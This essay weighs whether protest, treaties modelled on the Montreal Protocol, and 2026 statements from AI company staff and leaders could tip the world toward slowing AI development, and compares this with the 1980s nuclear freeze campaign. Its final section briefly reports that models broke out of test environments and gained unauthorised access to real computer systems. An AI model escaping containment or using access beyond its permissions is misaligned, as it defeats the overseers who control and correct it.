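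Matthews, who supports Extinction Rebellion, describes a policy campaign that did reach the 3.5% threshold. On 27 September 2019 about 170,000 people, 3.5% of New Zealand's population, joined a climate strike. Parliament passed a climate law six weeks later, but ministers had introduced the bill in May, so it is hard to say what the strike achieved. Researchers can usually agree on whether a dictator has fallen, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a movement had succeeded in regulating an industry.

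*How Peaceful Protest by Just 3.5 Percent of Americans*, an article from the Center for American Progress, presents all 323 campaigns as cases of transformative change, although many failed and most were violent.

The larger difficulty is that protest threatens a dictator more directly than it threatens an AI company. A dictator needs soldiers and officials to obey, and a crowd that includes their friends and relatives can lead them to stop obeying. An AI company needs engineers, chips, electricity, investors and customers, and a march takes none of these away. The marchers have to persuade legislators, who can respond with a weak law or an inquiry. Even a strong law needs enforcement for years after the protests end, and American marchers have no power over a laboratory in China.

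The threshold would also be hard to reach in the United States, where 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimated that between 2 million and 4.8 million joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025, and no protest about AI has come close to that turnout. Fisher (2026), in *Protest in Trump's America*, reports that 16% of Americans in a spring 2026 survey said they had taken part in a protest. This figure is not comparable with the 3.5% threshold, because it combines people who attended different events, whereas the rule counts those at one.

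Kuran's mechanism is also likely to be weaker among voters in a democracy, who can tell pollsters what they think of AI without risk. If most of their opposition is already on record, less of it can emerge suddenly. His account fits AI companies better, since employees may keep their worries private for fear of harming their careers, and each one who speaks up makes it easier for the next. By Lohmann's reasoning, a warning from an AI enthusiast might change many more minds than one from a known critic.

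Candour alone would not slow development, though, and Chenoweth's work on defections may be more useful here than the 3.5% rule. Recent research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that carefully targeted pressure can set off a cascade of defections even when very few people take part. Workers can also win a change of policy without bringing down a government. In February 2020 hospital staff in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus, and it shut all but three of the crossings. The government could not easily replace nurses at the start of an epidemic, but an AI company might replace striking engineers, or lose them to a competitor that carries on with the same work.

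## The Montreal Protocol and treaties that spread once enough states join

Even if protesters won a strict AI law in one country, developers elsewhere could carry on. Stopping them all would take an agreement between states, and such agreements tend to disappoint. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that environmental treaties would either attract many states but require little of them, or require a lot and attract few. Climate negotiators have since confirmed this "with depressing regularity", according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. The best-known exception is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It has 198 parties, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard*. The treaty penalised states that stayed out, and the penalty grew as others joined, so its rules may have created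 a tipping point.

### How the treaty worked

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the cheap and stable chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, could drift up to the ozone layer and destroy it. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and to unspecified "appropriate" measures. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. States signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

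The Montreal Protocol's first limits were modest. Industrialised countries had to hold their use of the main CFCs at its 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Developing countries that used little could wait another ten years. But a two-thirds vote could tighten the limits for every member, including those that had voted against, without new ratification. Members used this rule to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 1996 (DeSombre, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, 2000).

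Ratifying early carried little risk. The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no state would be bound while most of the market was outside the treaty. The European Economic Community and seven of its members, including Britain, ratified on the same day in December 1988. The treaty came into force about two weeks later with 30 parties.

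The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-members. Within a year, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and they planned to extend the ban to products containing CFCs. From 1993, a member's CFC exports to non-members would also count against its own limit. A non-member could escape the import bans if it met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, until they had little choice but to join.

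These penalties gave poor countries a reason to join but no money to replace their equipment. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund for that purpose. Much of the money went to companies in rich countries for equipment, chemicals and expertise, so those companies also gained when another poor country joined.

### DuPont and the substitutes

DeSombre shows that CFCs had no substitutes for most uses before the treaty, although people often assume that existing substitutes made the treaty easy. DuPont, a major American producer, had developed other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s but stopped looking for further substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s. It resumed in 1986, during the negotiations. That year an industry alliance still said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not appear in the foreseeable future.

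DuPont and the alliance nevertheless came to support an international treaty. They expected strict American rules and wanted their foreign competitors to face limits too. An international phase-out would also create a worldwide market for whoever invented the replacements. By 1988 companies were announcing competitively priced substitutes for some uses, such as electronics and food packaging. Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, so they were worth developing only because the law would force customers to buy them. The United States then taxed CFCs so heavily that by the mid-1990s many cost three times what they would have without the tax.

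Substitutes created a second reinforcing loop, alongside the trade rules. The prospect of limits led companies to invent substitutes, which made tighter limits affordable, and tighter limits enlarged the market for substitutes.

### How trade measures create a threshold

Barrett argues that the treaty succeeded because its trade measures changed the kind of game states were playing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, illustrate this with five identical states. A state that cuts pollution gives every state, including itself, 2 points, while one that keeps polluting earns 5 points only for itself. Each state also earns 3 points for every partner it trades freely with. With trade measures, a treaty member and a non-member put tariffs on each other, and each loses those 3 points.

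| Other states in the treaty | Join, no trade measures | Stay out, no trade measures | Join, with trade measures | Stay out, with trade measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Without trade measures, a state always gains 3 points by staying out, although all five would be better off if everyone joined (22 points each) than if nobody did (17 each). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it has no threshold. With trade measures, staying out is still better when two or fewer others have joined, but joining is better once three have. This makes it a coordination game with a tipping point at three members. If all five join, nobody pays a tariff, so the threat succeeds without lowering any state's payoff.

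The threshold is (N − 1)/2 + f/(2t) other states, where N is the number of states, f is the gain from free riding and t is the value of trade with one partner. Here it is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5. If trade is worth only 1 point per partner, the threshold rises to 3.5, and a state will join only if all four others do. Because outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs, the threshold is always more than half of the other states. A state that doesn't know what the others will do is therefore safer staying out, and a small committed minority can't tip the rest as it did in the naming game.

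An entry-into-force rule avoids this problem. If the treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it, the first to sign can't end up alone with 2 points. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five German students, with 20 groups playing each version of the game. In one version, a single player could commit the whole group to playing with trade measures, but nobody had to cooperate afterwards. In the other, the trade measures took effect only if the number of players voting for them passed the tipping point, and those players then had to cooperate.

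With the payoffs in the table, 19 of the 20 groups tried trade measures under each rule. Fifteen of the 19 coordinated successfully when one player could decide, and almost all did under the treaty-like rule. When trade was worth less and the threshold was four, all 20 groups tried trade measures if one player could decide, but fewer than half succeeded. Only three-quarters tried them under the treaty-like rule, and those groups succeeded.

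It is harder to show that the Montreal Protocol itself tipped. Membership rose from 30 in January 1989 to 170 by September 1999, but substitutes were improving and the fund was paying out during the same years, which could also explain the growth. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) uses ratification dates to estimate how states influenced one another, in a model where membership becomes more attractive over time even if no other states join. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this work as evidence that the trade restrictions led early ratifications to cause later ones.

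Some states may not have needed such pressure. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that most countries expected the benefits of action to exceed the costs, and that for some influential states this was true even if they acted alone. The treaty probably began with a core of states that wanted to act anyway, and the trade rules then brought in others.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

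Trade penalties might be unnecessary if fear of a disaster were enough to make states comply. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when states know where the danger begins and avoiding it is well worth the cost. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this in the laboratory.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. They did not tell the students that the game was about climate change. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and announced how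 many chips they meant to buy, but neither was binding.

When the group needed exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. A player who expected the other nine to contribute 135 chips could contribute the missing 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. In another version, players knew they needed 150 chips but not how much they would lose, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups avoided the loss.

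In a third version, a computerised wheel chose the required number, anywhere from 100 to 200, after everyone had paid. All ten groups failed. They proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged almost as many, but bought only 77. Groups that knew neither the required number nor the size of the loss bought 80 on average, and all failed too.

The reason is that one more chip lowers the risk more when the range is narrower. If a group is close to 200 chips, another €1 chip earns its buyer 5 cents and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents, so the buyer is 80 cents worse off. If the danger point is known to lie within a range of ten chips, the same chip lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so the buyer is 55 cents better off. Buying the chip pays off when the range is narrower than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

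*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested that prediction with ten groups for each of five ranges.

| Chips needed | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
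| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The first and last rows match the 2012 results and may come from the same sessions, so the two papers may be less independent as evidence than they seem.

AI looks like the bottom row, or worse. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people can no longer control it, and experts disagree about whether there is such a point. A government deciding whether to give up one more generation of models can't tell whether that generation would pass it. The government doesn't know the odds either, whereas the students knew that every number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a similar experiment in which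 cooperation suffered most when players did not know the probabilities.

Two of the findings are more encouraging. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, so governments may not need to agree on how bad an AI catastrophe would be, as long as they agree that it would be very bad. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people also cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Warnings about a point of no return could therefore bring some restraint, though probably too little.

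In the experiment, a group that bought 149 chips automatically lost €15 per person. Governments could agree on a similarly precise limit for AI, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, but a state that went slightly over it might suffer nothing. The international target of keeping global warming below 2°C has the same weakness. States would have to punish violations of a training cap themselves, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade rules.

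The experiments leave out much of real diplomacy. The students were equals, made one binding decision and had only a few euros at stake, whereas governments can respond to events and revise their policies. A serious AI accident that people survived might narrow the uncertainty about where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that such warnings tend to come late, when few options remain.

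### What could change the payoffs between states?

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the CFC trade is the trade in chips. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and their production depends on a few suppliers, notably TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. The states that control this supply could sell only to countries that accept limits on training and let inspectors verify compliance. As more of the supply chain came under the agreement, countries that stayed out would find it harder to get advanced chips.

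The most important feature of the Montreal rules was that a state outside the Protocol could escape the import bans by joining, or by meeting the limits without joining. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but China can't end these restrictions by limiting its own AI development, so they give it no reason to do so. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would weaken any later offer of chips in exchange for restraint.

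Members of an agreement could also restrict access to their markets. The European Union, for example, could refuse AI services from countries outside the agreement, which would give states with no leading AI company some influence over those that have one. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. If European hospitals and banks relied on American AI, cutting it off would hurt Europe too, so the United States might not believe the threat. The target could also retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. In the five-state model, retaliation raises the threshold and can remove it.

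Two proposals from 2025 would change the payoffs in other ways. In March, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a system of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. This would make racing less rewarding, but a state that misread a rival's intentions could start a war. In November, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap the computing power used to train AI and enforce the cap by tracking chips. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

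An AI treaty could also copy the entry-into-force rule, for instance by taking effect only when states with 90% of the world's advanced chips had ratified it. No state would then have to stop first, but the United States and China would each have a veto.

### Trust and temptation

Those two countries matter most, which makes the problem simpler in one respect. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* observes that each has a selfish reason to cut emissions if the world can't avoid a known climate threshold without both of them and each is confident that enough others will make cuts too. The same could be true of AI, but only if the temptation to race alone is small enough.

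Suppose each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 4 if both race. A country that holds back alone gets 0, and one that races alone gets 8. Each does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will too. Inspections could supply that confidence. But if racing alone earns 12 points, a country does better by racing even if it is certain the other is holding back, so inspections alone would not change its choice. A 5-point penalty for racing alone would restore the coordination game, and each country would then need to be only about 57% confident that the other would hold back. AI probably needs both verification to reduce distrust and penalties or shared benefits to offset a large temptation to race alone.

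The Montreal Protocol survived a lot of cheating. DeSombre reports that in some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were the most valuable smuggled goods after drugs, and that by industry estimates up to 20% of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market. An American government scientist warned that even 10% cheating could stop CFC levels in the atmosphere from falling. Still, ozone damage depends on the total amount released, so a treaty that most people obey prevents most of the damage. By contrast, if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, one secret project could defeat an AI treaty that everyone else obeyed.

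### Why AI is a harder case

Only a few countries can build the most capable AI, which should make negotiation easier but does not guarantee cooperation. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, and that what counts as small depends on the problem. Three countries are too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others. In the five-state example, a state gains 3 points by free riding and would lose 12 if it lost all its trade. If the gain from free riding were more than 12, trade measures could not create a threshold. CFCs were a minor part of any large economy, whereas a government that expects AI to bring military superiority might accept losing most of its trade to get it.

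AI companies also have no close equivalent of the substitutes that persuaded DuPont. A company that gave up CFCs could sell another refrigerant to the same customers, whereas one that gave up building superintelligence could sell only less powerful AI, which it probably sells already. Governments might create some of the missing incentive by sharing the benefits of safer AI with countries that accept limits, much as the ozone fund paid for new equipment. They would need to offer far more than the fund did, because the countries with the most to give up are the richest and most powerful.

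The danger of AI is also more disputed than the danger of ozone loss was. The ozone negotiators lacked final proof in 1987, but they had a specific mechanism that scientists could test, and voters could easily understand the risk of skin cancer. Predictions of an AI catastrophe concern systems that nobody has built, and a laboratory test can't settle them in the same way.

Rivalry alone need not rule out an agreement. The Soviet Union ratified the Montreal Protocol in November 1988, during the Cold War. But neither superpower expected CFCs to decide that conflict, and inspecting refrigerator factories reveals few military secrets. American and Chinese officials, by contrast, would have good reason to fear that inspectors in their data centres might learn about weapons or intelligence work. A pause in AI development would also be harder on the leading country, which would give up its advantage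 and suspect the other of using the time to catch up in secret.

Company leaders can't solve this on their own. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms made new commitments to slow down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses the consequences for both countries. Commitments by American companies don't bind Chinese ones. Before matching those commitments, the Chinese government would have to judge whether the American companies would keep their word and whether Washington would let them.

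## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, a mass movement in the United States demanded much the same thing that supporters of an AI treaty want now: a halt by two rival powers, with each able to verify the other's compliance. About 70% of Americans supported the idea, voters in nine states endorsed it, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution in its favour, but no freeze followed. Historians still disagree about whether the movement helped bring about the arms treaties later in the decade.

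### From a pamphlet to a million marchers

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, spoke to peace groups that wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. It proposed that both countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and new aircraft designed to carry them. Forsberg considered the two arsenals roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping. Each side's next generation of missiles would also threaten the other's missiles, giving both governments a reason to fire first in a crisis.

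Forsberg planned to spend several years winning over peace groups, then large organisations and the wider public, before taking the issue into elections. Local activists didn't wait, and in November 1980 they put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. Ronald Reagan, who promised a military build-up, carried 33 of the communities that voted on the freeze, and it passed in 30 of those, according to Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

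An article about the Massachusetts votes prompted a Californian couple, Jo and Nick Seidita, to start their own campaign, which collected more than 750,000 signatures. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. Each local win gave activists elsewhere a model to copy, creating a reinforcing loop. But officials in Washington who talked about winning a nuclear war probably drew as many people to the movement as the activists did.

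On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, the largest political rally the country had seen. They made up about 0.4% of the population, far below the 3.5% threshold in Chenoweth's rule. Later that year ten states voted on the freeze. Wisconsin voted first, in September, with 76% in favour. In November the freeze won 66% in New Jersey, 61.5% in Oregon and 52% in California. Arizona was the only state of the ten to reject it. About a third of the American electorate had the chance to vote on it.

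The polls suggest that the campaign mobilised a majority that already existed. Maar cites a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982 in which 60% favoured a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign for one. Support averaged 72% in five polls in 1983, almost the same as in 1982, so the march and the ballots seem to have changed few minds, but they led more people to act on their opinion and politicians to pay more attention.

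Much of that support was also conditional. *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1982) reported a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72% supported a freeze at present levels, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviet Union an advantage. Opponents could therefore win by persuading people that the Soviets were ahead, without having to defend the arms race.

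### What the House passed, and what it paid for

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, earlier than Forsberg had planned. In August the House rejected a freeze by two votes and chose an alternative that delayed a freeze until both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. Democrats gained seats in November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

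By then, opponents had added many exceptions to the resolution, which was not binding. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, nothing in it prevented the United States from modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Reagan's supporters also won an amendment, by 221 votes to 203, under which a freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a "reasonable" time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Another clause let each side replace old weapons one for one with the same type, but this was a smaller concession than it looks because Forsberg's own plan allowed similar replacements.

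The House debated the resolution for 42 hours. Robert Mackay reports in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that the House Republican leader, Bob Michel, compared it to "50 pounds of jello" and declared that the pure freeze had lost. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called the text ambiguous and inconsistent and said he could not responsibly support it.

Twenty days later the House approved money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. Each MX had ten warheads that could each hit a different target.

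| Date | What members voted on | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House: reductions first, in place of a freeze | 204–202 | Freeze rejected |
| 4 May 1983 | House: the amended freeze resolution | 278–149 | Freeze resolution passed |
| 24 May 1983 | House: money for the MX | 239–186 | MX continued |
| 20 July 1983 | House: cutting money for the first 27 MX missiles | 207–220 | MX continued |
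| 31 October 1983 | Senate: setting aside a freeze amendment | 58–40 | Freeze rejected |
| 1 November 1983 | House: stopping MX funds | 208–217 | MX continued |
| 16 May 1984 | House: stopping MX funds | 212–218 | MX continued |

The House has 435 members. If 278 of them voted for the freeze and 239 for the MX, at least 82 must have voted for both.

The MX votes show some movement towards restraint. The missile's majority shrank from 53 votes to 6 within a year, although the motions differed, so the margins are only roughly comparable. The House had also voted against MX money in December 1982. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* reports that Representative Geraldine Ferraro, who had twice supported the missile, changed sides in that vote and explained that she was "very much for the nuclear freeze", but it says the final blow was an unpopular plan to pack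 the missiles close together in Wyoming. Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984) counts 72 House Democrats who still backed the missile in May 1984, after their party had endorsed the freeze.

### Why no freeze came

The White House took the movement seriously. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another official, Robert McFarlane, ran a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies whose members toured the country arguing against the freeze. Reagan alleged that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

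The administration's alternatives probably did more damage to the freeze campaign than the accusations. In May 1982 Reagan announced talks on cutting long-range weapons. Moderate senators offered a "build-down", in which each new warhead would replace two old ones. In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against incoming missiles. Each proposal let politicians claim to be reducing the nuclear danger while new American weapons programs went ahead. Maar thinks the shield hurt the movement most, because it promised safety from nuclear war without having to trust Moscow. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to Reagan in July 1982, partly as an answer to the freeze.

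Leonid Brezhnev called for a freeze in May 1982, and the Soviet Union submitted a proposal to the United Nations the following year. Soviet backing supported the argument that a freeze suited the side that was ahead, even though a mutual halt needs two willing governments and the backing should in principle have helped. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, warned that a freeze might tempt the Soviets into nuclear blackmail or even a first strike.

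Verification was another problem. Satellites could count missile silos, but Forsberg's freeze also covered activity inside factories. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the most thorough neutral account from the time, sets out both sides. Supporters argued that a total ban is simpler to write than a partial one because negotiators have fewer permitted activities to define. Critics replied that some aircraft carry both nuclear and conventional bombs, that nobody had drafted a detailed text, and that inspections might be too intrusive for the Soviets and perhaps the Americans. A specialist writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 1983 thought known techniques could verify a halt in the production of bomb material, but pointed out that each side already had tens of tons from which to make more warheads.

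An AI treaty would face problems similar to those of a nuclear freeze. A data centre can train a dangerous model or run ordinary services, much as some aircraft could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Chips that companies already own would also still work after a ban on making more.

In December 1983 the campaign tried to make a freeze binding by asking Congress to suspend funding for tests of warheads and new missiles as long as the Soviets stopped too. Members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile, and the number of freeze supporters in Congress fell. The mood had also changed after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September. Walter Mondale ran for president in 1984 on a platform that included a freeze and lost heavily to Reagan, who by then was presenting himself as a peace candidate.

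Wittner writes that the movement lost media attention after 1983 and had dropped out of sight by the late 1980s. David Cortright, a scholar of the movement, thinks such accounts exaggerate its decline. In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022), he points to the rising membership of other peace groups after 1984 and to Congress's later decision to cut off funding for nuclear tests.

### Who gets the credit for the 1987 treaty?

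In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of that range. Wittner argues that the movement and Gorbachev had together "boxed in" Reagan. Maar and Cortright also think the movement changed policy, as does Stephanie Freeman in *Dreams for a Decade* (2023).

The treaty grew out of the zero option, an offer Reagan made in November 1981. The United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Wittner collected officials' recollections of the offer in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration of Ronald Reagan*. Several admitted that they had expected Moscow to refuse, which would have let the American deployment go ahead. Reagan recalled making the offer because thousands of Europeans were protesting, and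 one official told an activist that the idea came from the protesters' banners. Gorbachev eventually accepted the offer, and the administration could not easily withdraw it.

This is good evidence that protest affected the treaty, but the protesters were mostly Europeans. Reagan made the offer four months before the freeze resolution reached Congress.

There is a stronger case that the American campaign changed Reagan's language. In April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Other historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, stress that Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons. Both accounts could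 be true, since a president may act on an old conviction only when it becomes politically useful.

Luke Griffith (2025), reviewing Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, thinks it exaggerates the activists' influence. Reagan's negotiators never sought a freeze. The United States stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe, then gave them up in exchange for the Soviets giving up theirs. If both sides had frozen their forces in 1982, the Soviets would have kept some 600 intermediate-range missiles and the Americans would have had no comparable ones to trade. Forsberg did, however, want reductions to follow a freeze. J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson also question the movement's influence in their books.

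A broader claim is that American military strength forced the Soviet Union to give in. Herbert Abrams (2001), in a review of Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, dismisses as conservative mythology the idea that Reagan's hard line was decisive. Griffith's argument is narrower and harder to dismiss, because it concerns what the two sides exchanged.

The timing supports those who credit Gorbachev. Protest peaked in 1982 and 1983, four years before the treaty, and the zero option was on offer under three earlier Soviet leaders without producing an agreement. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed the ideas of Western peace groups. Gorbachev said so himself, though he had good reason to flatter them. Vivek Thangam's review of Freeman's book *Dreams for a Decade*, which has the same title as the book, is mostly favourable but describes the book's evidence as ranging from solid to circumstantial.

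Stan Riveles, a former arms negotiator, said at a discussion of Wittner's work that officials responded to the movement every day but also worked hard to shape public opinion themselves (Wilson Center, *Confronting the Bomb*). That seems about right. The movement probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate, and sooner, but there is little evidence that it could have produced a treaty without a change of leadership in Moscow.

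### From majority support to restraint

Voters and politicians had to give up very little to support the freeze. California's measure only required the governor to write to Washington. The House resolution did not stop any weapon, which is partly why members could vote for it and then fund the MX missile. The campaign lost some of them once it asked them to choose. A poll or resolution on slowing AI is similarly weak evidence of support unless it specifies something that voters or legislators would have to give up.

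The follow-up question in the New York Times/CBS poll is also worth copying in polls about AI. Majorities now say they want AI development to slow down, but their answers may depend on whether they think China would too.

A reinforcing loop spread the campaign from town to town, but no similar loop turned public support into policy. Instead, the campaign's growth set off balancing feedback. As it became more popular, the White House worked harder against it, and more politicians adopted its language without its demands. The campaign went from a pamphlet to a House majority in three years, which is fast for a political movement but would be slow compared with AI development.

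The campaign and its allies got their most concrete results where Congress could act without Soviet agreement. According to Cortright, a parallel campaign against the MX missile helped cut the planned number from 200 to 50. That took five years of lobbying over a single weapon, and the remaining missiles still carried 500 warheads.

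## The 2026 calls from inside AI companies to slow down

The freeze campaign had to persuade a government that wanted new weapons, whereas in 2026 the people running the leading AI companies said they were going too fast. If a tipping point toward restraint on AI is possible at all, September 2026 is the most likely time for it to have started.

### From the 2023 letter to the July statement

The open letter of March 2023 came mostly from outside the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published it, and more than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted a six-month pause that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if the companies refused. No leading company stopped training, no government stepped in, and Musk launched his own AI company a few months later.

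Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of that year were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, which didn't pause, but the point about thresholds is fair. Several companies can become more willing to slow down at the same time because extra time has become more useful, even if they don't influence one another.

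On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces the next AI. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

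The request was modest, so it was easy to sign. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Employees who signed were agreeing with their leaders, so the statement is a poor test of preference falsification and does not show how many employees would support something their company opposed.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", a reason for signing that fits the theory of tipping points. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued that the mechanisms were necessary because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so everyone had to slow down together.

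The statement made it common knowledge that many people at rival companies wanted a way to slow down. But no company promised to slow down if the others did, a promise that could have stopped the companies from waiting for each other to go first.

The number of signatories later rose to 1,171, an increase of about 3%. If seeing a thousand colleagues' names had persuaded hesitant employees to sign, the increase should have been larger. This is only weak evidence against a cascade among the staff, because the organisers may have done most of their recruiting before publication.

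### Nine hours on 12 September

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

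The post that 100 million people saw was blunt, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) shows that Coxon's argument was fairly specific. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

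The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system under control, though he thought the company was trying its best.

Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies.

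| US Eastern time, 12 September | Who | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | An essay of 3,800 words calling for slower development |
| About 11:00 | Elon Musk, SpaceX, which owns the former xAI | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreement "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 19:00 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, though the details need work |

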